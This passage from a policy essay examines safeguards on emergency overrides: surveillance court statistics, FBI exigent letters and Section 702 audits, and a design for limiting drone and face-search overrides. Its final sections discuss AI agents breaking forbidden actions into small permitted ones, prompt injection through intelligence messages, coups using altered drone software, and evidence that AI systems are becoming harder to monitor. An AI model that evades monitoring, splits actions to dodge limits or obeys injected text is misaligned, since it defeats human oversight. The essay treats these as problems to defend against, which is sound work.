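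The American figures for 2025 support the second explanation, because they show many more changes and refusals once drafts are counted. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the surveillance court had approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and had changed the proposed orders in eight of them. But the government normally has to send the court a draft at least seven days before it wants a decision, and the court system's own figures, which the department's letter also gives, include what happened to the drafts. Judges changed or refused 39% of the 257 proposed applications in that count, which also covered physical searches: they modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. They granted the other 157 as proposed.

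The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which publishes these figures, says in its report for 2024 that it counts a denial when a judge warns that a draft application will fail and the government drops it. It counts only substantive changes as modifications, such as a shorter duration or a new duty to report to the court. In 2024 the judges decided 351 applications. They modified or partly denied 24% of them and denied none in full.

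The same pattern appears in Britain. Commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases in 2024, and in most of these they then received enough to approve. For communications data, IPCO's staff rejected only 65 requests but returned 29,129, about 9% of their decisions, for more work. Counting only refusals would miss nearly all of this scrutiny.

Judges also refuse requests on substantive grounds. In January 2025 the American court denied an FBI request to use a classified surveillance technique because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each targeted facility. In February the court rejected a plan to collect intelligence on drug trafficking under Section 702, then approved it in April after the government tightened the rules protecting Americans.

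These figures are good evidence against the simplest version of the rubber-stamp theory, but they don't show how many bad requests get through. If judges refuse only bad requests, the refusal rate is the share of requests that are bad multiplied by the chance that a judge catches one. Commissioners refused 8 of 3,036 hacking warrants, or 0.26%. That would happen if 0.3% of the requests were bad and judges caught 88% of them, missing about one a year. It would also happen if 5% were bad and judges caught 5% of those, missing about 144 a year.

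A second judge could help separate these cases by deciding a random sample of old requests again, without knowing what the first judge decided. If the two often disagreed, at least one of them would be making mistakes. The test would not reveal false statements in the requests, because those could deceive both judges.

The second explanation is also weaker in emergencies. An ordinary application can be revised before surveillance starts, but in an emergency the surveillance has already begun when the judge reads the application. The threat of losing the material if the judge refuses may still discourage weak requests. It would deter a drone commander much less, because a refusal cannot undo a strike.

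### The FBI's broken promises

Between 2003 and 2006 the FBI used an emergency procedure that lacked almost everything listed in the table. The Justice Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, investigated the procedure and published reports in 2007, 2008 and 2010.

To get someone's phone records, the FBI normally needed a subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand that a senior FBI official can sign without a judge's approval. After the attacks of September 2001, agents began to use "exigent letters" instead. In a typical letter, agents told a phone company that there was an emergency and that the FBI had already asked prosecutors for subpoenas, which would follow as soon as possible. The company then handed over the records.

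The 2007 report could not confirm any case in which agents had asked for the subpoena before sending such a letter. Many letters did not concern emergencies at all. The 2010 report counted 722 letters and found that agents had also asked for records by e-mail, by telephone and on sticky notes. These informal requests were easy to make because employees of three phone companies worked in the same office as the FBI unit that made them.

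FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004, but they tried to regulate it rather than stop it, and it continued for about two more years. In 2006 officials issued 11 "blanket" national security letters to cover records the FBI already held, which the Inspector General found improper. In some applications, FBI staff also told the surveillance court that they had obtained phone records by legal process when they had used exigent letters or other informal requests. The court could not have learned this from the applications alone.

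Three safeguards in the American emergency law were missing:

- **Automatic filing.** Agents had to remember to request the promised papers after they already had what they wanted, and nobody reliably tracked whether they did. If sending a letter had also opened a case with a prosecutor, the unanswered cases would have piled up in someone else's office.
- **Automatic cut-off.** The companies handed over the records in one go, so there was no continuing surveillance to stop. The FBI could instead have locked the records after seven days unless the papers had arrived.
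- **Notice to a court.** No judge knew that the letters existed, and the few people who could see the pattern worked for the FBI or the phone companies.

The missing filings best explain why the individual promises failed. The practice probably lasted more than three years because nobody outside was notified; a judge who received hundreds of notices would have had reason to ask where the subpoenas were. Automatic filing inside the FBI might not have been enough, given what its lawyers did when they found out. This is only one case, and we can't test how adding any single safeguard would have changed it.

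National security letters still don't require a judge's approval, and the Justice Department's figures for 2025 add up to about 29,200 requests made through them. For the drones, the software that issues an override credential should notify the court in the same step. If jamming blocks the notice, the drones could still act, but the credential should expire sooner.

### A year of emergency tariffs

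Where the law doesn't require court approval by a deadline, someone harmed by an override has to sue, and the override usually continues while the courts decide. President Trump's 2025 tariffs show how long that can take. They included the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China that Congress had tried to challenge. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents regulate imports and other transactions in an emergency but doesn't mention tariffs.

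| Stage | Date reached | Days since previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First tariffs take effect | 4 February 2025 | |
| A group of small businesses sues | 14 April 2025 | 69 |
| The Court of International Trade rules against the tariffs | 28 May 2025 | 44 |
| A federal appeals court agrees, by 7 to 4 | 29 August 2025 | 93 |
| The Supreme Court agrees, by 6 to 3 | 20 February 2026 | 175 |

The government collected tariffs under the contested power for 381 days before final judgment. The first court took only 44 days to decide, but the appeals court suspended that court's order the next day, and the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. For 268 of the 381 days, or 70%, the government was collecting tariffs that a court had already found unlawful.

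The argument for the suspension was serious. The first court might have been wrong, and the government said that ending the tariffs suddenly would undermine its trade negotiations. If the Supreme Court had upheld the tariffs, halting them early would have deprived the president of a lawful power for nine months. But suspending a ruling during an appeal also gives whoever holds an unlawful override an incentive to appeal, because they can keep using it in the meantime.

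The courts moved fast by their usual standards, and the main question was what a statute meant. A dispute over whether drones were facing an attack could take longer, because it would involve secret evidence and judges often defer to the executive on such matters. The tariff case therefore doesn't establish a typical duration, but it shows that a challenge can take more than a year even when the courts expedite it and the challengers win at every stage in the table.

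On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump ordered a new global tariff under a different statute, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. This time, the tariff would lapse after 150 days unless Congress extended it.

### What a judge can undo

A court can reverse a tariff payment but undo only part of the harm the tariff caused. The government can refund the company that paid the tariff, with interest. It can't easily find every customer who paid a higher price as a result, and a refund comes too late for a shop that has closed.

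Surveillance is also hard to undo. Police can delete a face scan and the match it produced, as Article 5 requires, but the officers will remember where they saw the suspect. Other agencies may also have copies, or an AI system may have used the data to update a watchlist. Deletion works only if a log records where the data went, and someone outside the police should check that the data was deleted.

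The value of a judge's refusal depends on how quickly an override does harm and how much of the harm is reversible. Suppose an unjustified override would do equal harm every day for *T* days. A judge stops it on day *D* and can undo a share *u* of the harm so far. The fraction of the total harm that remains is

(*D*/*T*) × (1 − *u*)

If surveillance would otherwise last 30 days and the judge can undo half the harm already done, a refusal on day 3 leaves 5% of the harm that the full 30 days would have caused. A refusal on day 7 leaves about 12%. This calculation assumes that harm builds up evenly, so it doesn't apply to a missile strike, which does all its harm at once.

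An "act now, apply soon" rule therefore suits actions that a court can stop or reverse, such as watching a street, freezing an account or holding a drone over a border. If the action involves force, the court has to do more beforehand. A judge could approve conditions in peacetime, for example that the commander may override the AI systems only inside the country's own airspace and only when two separately run radars show an attack. A duty judge, reached by secure line, could decide on anything outside those conditions.

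An enemy who learns the advance conditions can design an attack that doesn't meet them, and the duty judge may not answer in time. The court could keep the details secret and revise them after exercises. It could also let the commander override the AI systems more freely against unmanned targets, since a mistake there would be less likely to kill anyone.

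## Review after the event

A judge who rules on an override within days sees only what officials can assemble by then. Someone who reviews it months later can use the whole record, including anything the officials left out. The override has normally ended by that time, so reviewers can only expose misuse, correct some of the harm and punish the people responsible.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an inspector examines the drone commander's 02:00 strike. The record has to include every strike, because the inspector will never hear of one that nobody recorded. The inspector also needs a standard that the commander knew beforehand, such as a rule that two separately run radars must show an attack. If the rule requires only that commanders act reasonably, a good lawyer can defend almost any strike. The inspector should judge the commander by what was knowable at 02:00, so that honest commanders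 aren't punished for bad luck.

The commander must have no say over the inspector's job, budget or access to evidence. The inspector also needs a deadline, or the review may continue until witnesses have forgotten what happened and the commander has retired. A finding of misuse must have consequences, such as loss of the power to override, a court martial, or compensation for the families of people killed by mistake. A finding of honest error should lead to fixing the cause, such as a radar display that commanders keep misreading.

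### The chance of catching misuse

Reviewers with limited time often check only a sample. Let *f* be the share of uses they review, *d* the chance that a review spots misuse when there is some, and *n* the number of times someone misuses the override. Each misuse escapes with probability 1 − *fd*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ

Suppose reviewers check 10% of all uses and spot 80% of the misuse they look at. They would then have an 81% chance of catching someone who misuses the override 20 times, but only an 8% chance of catching someone who misuses it once.

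| Share of uses reviewed | Chance that a review spots misuse | Chance of catching one misuse | At least one of five | At least one of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 80% | 8% | 34% | 81% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 99.97% | Almost certain |

Reviewing a sample of overrides can work for a hospital that worries about habitual snoopers. But a single wrongful missile strike is a disaster, so an inspector should review every use of the drone override and have enough time for each one. Reviewing every use carelessly catches little more than reviewing a tenth of them well.

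The formula holds only if each review is an independent chance to catch the misuser, but some people may fool the reviewer every time. Suppose reviewers still check a tenth of uses, and recognize every misuse they check by 80% of misusers but none by the other 20%, who write very convincing reasons. The chance of catching a randomly chosen misuser within 20 misuses is then 70% instead of 81%, and it can never rise above 80%.

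*f* must also be a share of all uses, including any that were never logged. The FBI's searches of Americans' messages show how easily reviewers can overestimate *f*.

### FBI searches of Americans' messages

Section 702 surveillance of foreigners, which continues despite the law's lapse in June 2026, also picks up their messages with Americans. The FBI receives the messages of about 3% of the foreign targets, and its staff can search them for an American's name, phone number or e-mail address. They would need a court order to target that American directly. The searches raise a problem similar to that of emergency overrides, because officials get around a normal safeguard and other people check afterwards.

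A proper search must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be no broader than necessary. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2025) reports that department lawyers found a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests of 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

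Many staff had misunderstood the rules, and the software made their mistakes worse. FBI systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so some people searched it without knowing. A batch tool also let users run thousands of searches for a single stated reason.

The FBI's reforms came from several sources, including the surveillance court, the department's leaders and Congress. The table shows the number of distinct search terms about Americans that FBI staff used each year to the end of November. "Americans" here includes companies and other organizations.

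| Year | Search terms | Main changes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Users already choose a reason from a menu before reading results |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Systems leave out Section 702 data unless users opt in; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; users type their own reasons |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior officials approve searches on politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects |
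| 2023 | 57,094 | Users give reasons before searching; lawyers approve all batches; penalties rise for repeated negligence |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Lawyers approve every search for an American; DOJ audits every one that the FBI records as such |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI disables and rebuilds a filter tool whose searches it had not recorded |

#### What the reforms changed

The switch to opting in took effect in the summer of 2021. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, writes in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) that searches for Americans then fell by 93%, from 3,171,012 in the first half of the year to 223,041 in the second. But almost all of the searches in the first half came from one user's huge batches, which concerned possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The rule that lawyers must approve large batches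 also began in June.

Between 2020 and 2022, a comparison that leaves out the 2021 spike, the number of search terms fell by 86%. Other reforms contributed, but the new default probably accounted for much of the drop, because it prevented searches that nobody had meant to make without relying on a reviewer to notice them.

The written reasons improved more slowly. In 2021 the surveillance court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu produced real explanations, a problem hospitals had also had. The FBI then made users type the specific facts behind each search for an American. Among the searches that DOJ lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after the 2024 law. The lawyers believe that writing a reason makes people think about the rule, and it also gives an auditor something to check. Some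 staff found ways to read the results without giving a reason. In September 2023 the FBI changed its systems to require one before the search.

The clearest evidence for the separate effect of prior approval comes from batch searches. DOJ found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches between 2019 and 2021. Lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, and by the time of the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's review, DOJ had found only two batch searches since then that failed the legal standard. Staff had almost stopped using batches at first, which could explain the early results, but according to PCLOB, improper searches remained rare even as searches in batches rose from 673 in 2024 to 3,486 in 2025. Prior approval is especially worth the effort for batches because a lawyer who stops one bad batch can prevent thousands of improper searches.

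The 2024 law is harder to credit with the fall from 57,094 search terms to 5,518. It took effect on 20 April 2024, nearly five months into the year that the second figure covers. At the previous year's pace, the FBI would have used about 22,000 terms in those months, four times the actual total for the whole year. Searches must therefore have fallen by at least three-quarters before Congress required approval and audit for every one. The penalties introduced in June 2023 may have contributed. In September 2023 the FBI also removed Section 702 data from a system that had let staff search many databases at once.

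#### What the audit found

In the year after the law passed, DOJ lawyers audited 9,089 searches that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. They found that 127 broke the rules, which gives a compliance rate of 98.6% (PCLOB prints 98.66%). Most of the failures were minor:

- 59 met the legal standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because the user had not obtained a lawyer's approval
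- 37 contained typing errors
- 13 were broader than they should have been, usually because the user left out a limit that a lawyer had approved
- 18 lacked enough facts to justify the search

Only about one search in 500 didn't comply because the user had too little reason to make it. This is good evidence that the careless mass searching of earlier years had stopped, although an exact comparison isn't possible because earlier compliance rates came from samples of field offices. One analyst's misunderstanding raised the FBI's overall error rate from 1.61% to 5.29% in the six months to May 2024.

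The audit is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse. Auditors start from the user's own explanation and ask for more information if they need it, so an agent who invented a plausible link between a neighbour and a foreign spy might pass the audit. The inspector general's staff did not check individual searches, so *d* is unknown for agents who lie skilfully.

Few people suffered serious consequences. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new penalty rules and found negligence in six. Those six employees lost access to Section 702 data until they completed more training. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The low number may be fair, since typing errors don't deserve punishment, but the FBI itself decides who was negligent.

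#### The searches nobody counted

In August 2024, DOJ lawyers visiting an FBI field office noticed a filter in the main search system. After an initial search, a user could choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The lawyers concluded in February 2025 that each use of the filter was a new search. But the system had never recorded these uses as searches, so it had not prompted users for a reason or a lawyer's approval, and the auditors had never seen them. The FBI disabled the filter, changed it so that every use counted as a search, and later switched it back on.

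Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the search totals for 2024 and 2025 and the true compliance rate are therefore unknown. Earlier totals may also be too low, since PCLOB dates the filter to 2014. DOJ cannot reconstruct the missing searches because the system did not keep the necessary data.

PCLOB considers the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed a subset of the messages that the first search had already returned. DOJ lawyers thought most of the filter searches would have met the legal standard if the first search did.

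That is a reasonable argument about how many extra messages agents could see, but it doesn't address the objection about the audit. An agent could search for a foreign target without a lawyer's approval, then use the filter to pick out one American's messages. The audit would have missed this even though it covered every recorded search for an American. In the formula, *f* was 100% for those recorded searches and zero for searches through the filter. The critics have no evidence that anyone abused the filter, and DOJ's inquiry found no sign that staff had used it for sensitive subjects, but this is weak reassurance because there is no record of past uses.

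Users can also keep a search out of the full audit by labelling it wrongly. DOJ lawyers checked 10,667 searches that the FBI had labelled as not concerning Americans and found 64 that did. Most such errors were probably honest, and one person relying on outdated guidance made many of them. But one of the six negligent employees had deliberately used the wrong label to read the results without typing a reason.

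The lawyers discovered the filter by watching people work, and might never have found it from the logs, which didn't include it. Yet they still have no direct access to the search systems and rely on weekly records from the FBI. An inspector of the drone override should be able to use the commander's console, try every button in a safe test mode, and confirm that each one creates a log entry.

#### Whether the reviewers are independent

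The DOJ lawyers work outside the FBI, but they and the FBI both answer to the attorney general. The FBI's own audit office is part of the agency it checks. During the review by the DOJ inspector general, the office's national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen positions vacant. In 2025 the FBI abolished the office's senior post and moved the office into a larger division. The legal duty to audit every search was due to end by 20 April 2026, and the inspector general urged the DOJ lawyers to continue the audits anyway.

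Sensitive searches need the closest attention, because a government could use them against its opponents or the press. They rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI had not formally studied why, but it suggested that staff had a greater operational need and now understood the rules better. The deputy director must approve searches on politicians and journalists, but the FBI keeps no record of the requests they turn down. Without those records, a reviewer can't tell whether the approval step stops any searches. The inspector general recommended recording refusals in a simple spreadsheet. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy.

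The surveillance court is the most independent reviewer, and its rulings prompted several of the reforms. Its criticism puts less pressure on the government if the public never reads it. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the Trump administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to conceal its misconduct.

### Audit fatigue

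Review can also discourage proper uses. FBI and DOJ staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that forms, repeated questions from auditors and fear of punishment had led some agents to stop making searches they should have made. They called this "audit fatigue". If agents are skipping such searches, the FBI might fail to connect a foreign plotter with an accomplice in the United States.

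There is little evidence that the approvals and audits discouraged searches. No one the inspector general's staff interviewed admitted to being reluctant to search, though many had heard that others were. Neither the FBI nor DOJ has systematically studied why searches fell. The number of search terms rose by 34% in 2025, while the approvals and audits continued. However, DOJ has heard that some agents read through the data by hand instead of searching it, which would be slow and could expose more Americans' messages than a narrow search.

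The FBI could test the claim with old cases. Experienced analysts would receive the facts the agents had at the time, without knowing what the agents did, and list the searches they themselves would have made. If the agents had skipped many of these searches, and some of those searches would have found important messages, audit fatigue would be a real danger. If the skipped searches would have found nothing, the fall in searches would mostly represent less intrusion.

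Careful users need not fear review. One field office went further than the law by requiring written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, including those for foreigners. Staff there told the inspector general that they appreciated the "top cover" of being able to show that a lawyer had agreed. Almost everyone interviewed also wanted a practice system where mistakes would have no consequences. Drone commanders should rehearse overrides in exercises and know that an honest misreading of the radar will lead to training rather than prosecution.

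Just Security proposes replacing much of the internal checking with court warrants. An agent with a weak case would then risk only a refusal, rather than discipline months later. Under most of the proposals, the FBI could first check whether the American had been in contact with a target. Government statistics suggest that this step would remove between 62% and 98% of cases. At the 2025 level, judges would have to consider about 150 to 2,800 applications a year. The lower figure looks manageable, but the higher one is about eleven times the 257 proposed applications in the surveillance court's 2025 figures. Warrants also take time, so the FBI would still need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to review how agents used it.

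### An e-mail on the same night

A quick review after a misuse can prevent the next one. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, tested a very simple version at a large academic hospital. Between January and July 2018, the hospital's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they were not treating.

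About half of them, 219 people chosen at random, received an e-mail that night saying that they had opened a patient's record without a known work reason and that unauthorized access violated the patient's privacy. The other 225 received no e-mail. By the end of July, 4 of the warned employees (2%) had opened a record without permission again, compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

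Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the write-up has flaws. It calls the trial "nonrandomized" although it describes random selection, and its methods section mentions an unrelated test of Medicaid costs. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records. The result comes from a single hospital, and the effect might be much smaller at another.

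The warnings mostly stopped people from returning to the same record. Of the 326 repeat intrusions by employees who received no e-mail, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who look up a different patient each time. It also can't show whether the prospect of an e-mail deters a first intrusion, because everyone in it had already committed one.

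The e-mails probably worked by convincing people that somebody was watching. A survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, found that both the certainty and the severity of punishment predicted whether staff intended to follow the privacy rules. Intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the trial also suggests that certainty matters. The e-mail told recipients that the hospital had already noticed what they had done, while the warning screen in Porto, which more than half of users clicked past, described only what might happen to them.

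An override system could easily send the user a message within an hour of each use, describing what they did and naming the person who will review it. If a thief had used a commander's login, the commander would learn of it from the message, unless the thief also had access to the commander's mail.

### When success removes the reviewer

A hospital employee who snoops on a neighbour can still be punished afterwards, because snooping gives the employee no power over the privacy office. But a commander who uses the drones to seize the government might gain power over every inspector, prosecutor and judge in the country, and would then face punishment only if the attempt failed.

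Suppose an attempt to seize power succeeds with probability *s* and would be worth *G* to the commander. If it fails, a court imposes a punishment with probability *p*, and the punishment costs the commander *L*. If it succeeds, nobody punishes the commander. On average, the attempt is a bad bet only if

(1 − *s*)*pL* > *sG*

If punishment is certain after a failure (*p* = 1) and the attempt has a 10% chance of success, a punishment one-ninth as large as the prize is enough to deter it. At a 50% chance, the punishment must be larger than the prize, and at 90% it must be more than nine times as large. Better logs and inspectors can raise *p*, but once it reaches 1, the only ways to strengthen deterrence are harsher punishment, which also has a limit, and making success less likely. People who want power may also overrate their chances or care little about prison, so this calculation is optimistic.

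Yoon Suk Yeol received a life sentence because martial law collapsed within hours. If his troops had kept the National Assembly closed, he might have been able to choose who investigated the events of that night. His officers could not know whether martial law would hold, and some of those who held back may have been thinking of a future trial. Fear of later punishment can therefore restrain human subordinates even when it fails to stop the leader, but it cannot restrain drones.

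A head of government can also weaken reviewers without a coup, by lawful or disputed means. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them. Also in January, he dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. The board's 2026 report on Section 702 was therefore a staff report, issued without a vote by a quorum. The staff still published useful figures, and the Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed. But officials who expect the president to protect them have less reason to fear a reviewer's findings.

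Punishment sometimes comes after a regime falls. Argentina's military rulers lost power in 1983, and a civilian court convicted five of them two years later. President Carlos Menem pardoned them in 1990, although courts later reopened some of the cases. A leader who expects to rule for decades will probably give little weight to such a distant risk. Keeping copies of the override log in another country would at least put the evidence out of that leader's reach.

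## Combining the tools for AI systems that control force or surveillance

A copy of the log in another country preserves evidence of a wrongful strike but can't stop the next one. An expiry date on the override can, although it doesn't punish anyone for the first strike. A designer therefore has to combine the tools and check that the failure of one doesn't disable the rest.

### A complete override

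The table gives a full set of limits for the drone override, and another for a police system that searches a city's cameras for a face. Suppose the police system also uses three AI systems, two of which must normally agree that a search is lawful, and that the country has 200 drones with two missiles each. All the numbers are invented, and a real designer would adjust them after exercises.

| Setting | Armed drones | Face search across a city's cameras |
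|---|---|---|
| Actions it never unlocks | Strikes on ground targets or outside the country's airspace; changes to keys, clocks, logs or these limits | Searches for legislators, judges, journalists or everyone at a gathering; changes to keys, clocks, logs or these limits |
| Grounds | Two separately run radars show an attack | A named person poses an immediate danger to life |
| Approval | Two of three officers check the data on their own devices and sign within ten minutes of each other | One officer from a different unit signs, and the software notifies a duty judge at once |
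| Size | 10 drones and 20 missiles a day, unless a duty judge allows more | One face per search, and ten searches a day across the whole force |
| Duration | 24 hours; two officers can renew it, for 30 days at most without a new law | 24 hours; only a judge can extend it |
| Copies of the log | The court, the legislature and an ally abroad, which holds an encrypted copy | The court and the privacy regulator |
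| If nobody ratifies it | The override ends after 72 hours | The search ends after 24 hours and police delete the results |
| Review | The legislature's inspector, who serves one fixed term, examines every launch | The privacy regulator examines every search |
| Changes to the system | Seven days' notice and the court's agreement | The same |

The limit on size restricts attacks that are too fast for any deadline to stop. Without it, all 200 drones might fire their 400 missiles within a minute, long before a 24-hour credential expired. The officers can release at most 20 missiles a day without a judge, or 60 before the legislature has to vote. The limit has to apply to the day's total, because otherwise the officers could get around it by issuing ten small credentials in a row.

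Banning ground targets would make the override useless against invading tanks, but it also rules out the use of the drones that would most help a coup. A country with a long land border might allow ground targets in a strip along it.

The police override relies more on the judge, who can still prevent most of the harm by refusing a search after a few hours.

### Three attempts to misuse the drones

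#### A rogue officer

Officer A faces trial for corruption and wants to shoot down the plane carrying the main witness. The drones need two signatures and A has only one key, so A cannot act alone. Officer B is also hard to fool, because B's device takes its data straight from the radars and shows a scheduled airliner. A would have to recruit the commander, a second officer and somebody at each radar station, and any of those four could report A. If they all joined in, the drones would shoot down the plane, and only the log and the inspector could then expose them.

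A rogue officer could also do harm by refusing. If A secretly works for an enemy and never confirms a real attack, both of the other officers have to be available. If each is reachable 90% of the time, the override will fail in 19% of emergencies instead of about 3%. A reserve officer could step in for anyone who doesn't answer, but should not replace an officer who refuses, or the commander could keep calling people until somebody agreed.

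#### A thief with one credential

A thief who steals the commander's login can send a request, but two officers still have to sign it, and the real commander receives a message about a request they never made. Stealing one officer's key provides only one of the two signatures. The thief might instead copy the emergency credential after the officers have signed it. The copy is useless without the commander's console if the drones require every firing order to carry a new signature from a chip inside that console.

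The approval rule therefore stops the thief unless the thief also controls what the officers see, as the attackers at Bybit did. The same settings would obstruct an AI agent that obtained a login, although denying agents any access to emergency credentials is safer.

A thief could send false requests every night until the officers approved one without looking. After the third refusal, it would be better for an officer to telephone the commander on a separate line than to lock the login, because an enemy could trigger the lock minutes before a real attack.

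#### A head of government who chose the officers

Suppose the head of government has lost an election and wants to stay in power. The leader appointed the commander and all three officers, and loyal staff at both radar stations report an attack that isn't happening. The drones accept the credential because every signature is genuine, so the attempt succeeds for the first 72 hours.

The other settings limit what the leader gains. With twenty missiles a day, usable only against aircraft, the leader could kill a planeload of opponents but could not hold a capital city. The court and the ally abroad have copies of the log. After 72 hours the drones reject any credential that the legislature has not signed, which stops a leader without a majority there, provided the members can meet. A leader with a loyal majority, as in El Salvador, could continue for 30 days and then have the same majority pass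 a new law.

Giving the armed forces, the legislature and the court one key each would make the override harder to start. This would protect the country until the leader had filled the legislature and the court with supporters, which usually takes years.

The leader could also ignore the override and order technicians to install software that skips the signature check. The design requires seven days' notice and a court's agreement for any change, but the technicians would be replacing the software that enforces those requirements. Someone who has the drones, their designs and enough time can also replace the computers inside them. The remaining protections are that the technicians may refuse or an outsider may notice.

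A plotter might need to alter only a few drones to seize power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, suggests as an informal estimate that a plotter could succeed with 10% of the forces if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Requiring a valid credential before drones act could create this situation, because twenty altered drones could attack while the other 180 stayed on the ground. Lawful officials, perhaps the speaker of the legislature and a senior judge acting together, would need a way to use the 180, and that override would need limits too.

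An inspector could find the altered drones by comparing hashes, which act as fingerprints for software. Forethought recommends hashing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, right after training and storing the hash in several safe places. If 20 of the 200 drones had altered software, checking 10 at random would give a 66% chance of finding at least one, and checking 30 would give a 97% chance. The inspector has to read the drone's memory directly, because altered software could report the old hash.

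### How the tools depend on one another

One faulty clock could defeat several limits. If the leader's technicians set the drones' clocks back by a week, expired credentials would work again, the 72-hour deadline would not arrive, and the drones' logs would give the wrong time for every launch. Once a drone has received a log checkpoint signed by the witnesses and dated 14:00 on Tuesday, its software can refuse any earlier time. Jamming would block newer checkpoints, so the drone still needs its own clock that only moves forward.

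Ratification depends on an accurate record. If the log omits 12 of the 20 missiles fired, the legislature will vote on a much smaller strike than the one that took place, unless it receives the armoury's count without going through the commander's staff.

The person who holds the override must not be able to close the office that reviews its use. In this design, the legislature appoints the inspector and sets the office's budget, and the inspector can visit the drones without the commander's permission.

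Time limits and inspections also depend on each other. A time limit is easy to defeat with automatic renewals if no inspector looks for them, and an inspector who finds misuse during a long emergency has little effect if the override never expires.

A designer can check for hidden connections by listing who maintains the clock, the log, the signature check and the missile count. If the same contractor maintains all four, an attacker who gets into that contractor's systems may defeat every limit at once.

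### What AI changes

Armed AI systems can finish an action before a person has read the first alert. Forethought notes that reviewing logs later helps mainly when someone misusing an AI system needs many harmful responses from it, whereas in a military one harmful response might be enough for a catastrophe. It concludes that armed forces should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust. A country that deploys them anyway has to focus mostly on limits that apply before the action, such as forbidden targets and a maximum number of missiles.

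AI agents can also break a large forbidden action into many small permitted ones. The police force in the table may search for only one face at a time, but an agent that made 300 such searches in an evening could list most of the people at a protest. The daily total of ten prevents this for emergency searches. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and describe the problem as still open for AI agents in general. They argue that people should be able to trace each action to whoever authorized it, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. The two main gaps they name are limits on combined actions and permission checks at the moment an agent acts.

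#### Fewer people to refuse

South Korea's martial law failed partly because soldiers held back. Davidson explains how soldiers behave during coups with a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so they try to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If the announcement is credible and nobody contradicts it, even soldiers who dislike the new rulers may go along with them.

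If that theory is right, a public deadline makes a coup harder. Once everybody can see that the override lapsed at 02:00, an officer has a reason to expect other officers to refuse orders too. The deadline has this effect only on people, because a drone follows its software regardless of what other drones do or whether the coup seems likely to succeed. Davidson also points out that programming military robots to obey the head of state might be completely legal under current American law.

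The design can replace some of the protection that came from soldiers refusing orders by requiring signatures from officers, judges and legislators. But thousands of soldiers could refuse an order, whereas the drone override depends on a few dozen people whose names the leader knows.

#### Approvers who share an AI system

Three officers who look independent may all rely on the same AI assistant to interpret the radar. If the assistant mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, all three may approve the override. Forethought similarly warns that military systems from several companies still have a single point of failure if the companies all used one developer's AI to build them.

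An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in something the assistant reads, such as an intelligence message (prompt injection). Surapani and colleagues treat this as a way around authorization, because it gives text from an untrusted source a human's authority.

Using a different AI model for each officer helps keep their judgments independent, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. At least one officer should judge the raw radar picture before seeing any AI summary. To measure how independent the officers are, the organizers of an exercise could feed the same false summary to one assistant at a time, then to all three, and count how often two officers approve.

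### Whether AI leaves more to audit

AI may also make misuse easier to investigate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that AI systems are in principle "much more auditable than humans". They write out their reasoning before they act, whereas a human officer's reasons for firing may exist only in memory. The systems also create records automatically, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour.

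Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, weaken the part of this argument about thinking out loud. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

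The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives figures from three of the tests:

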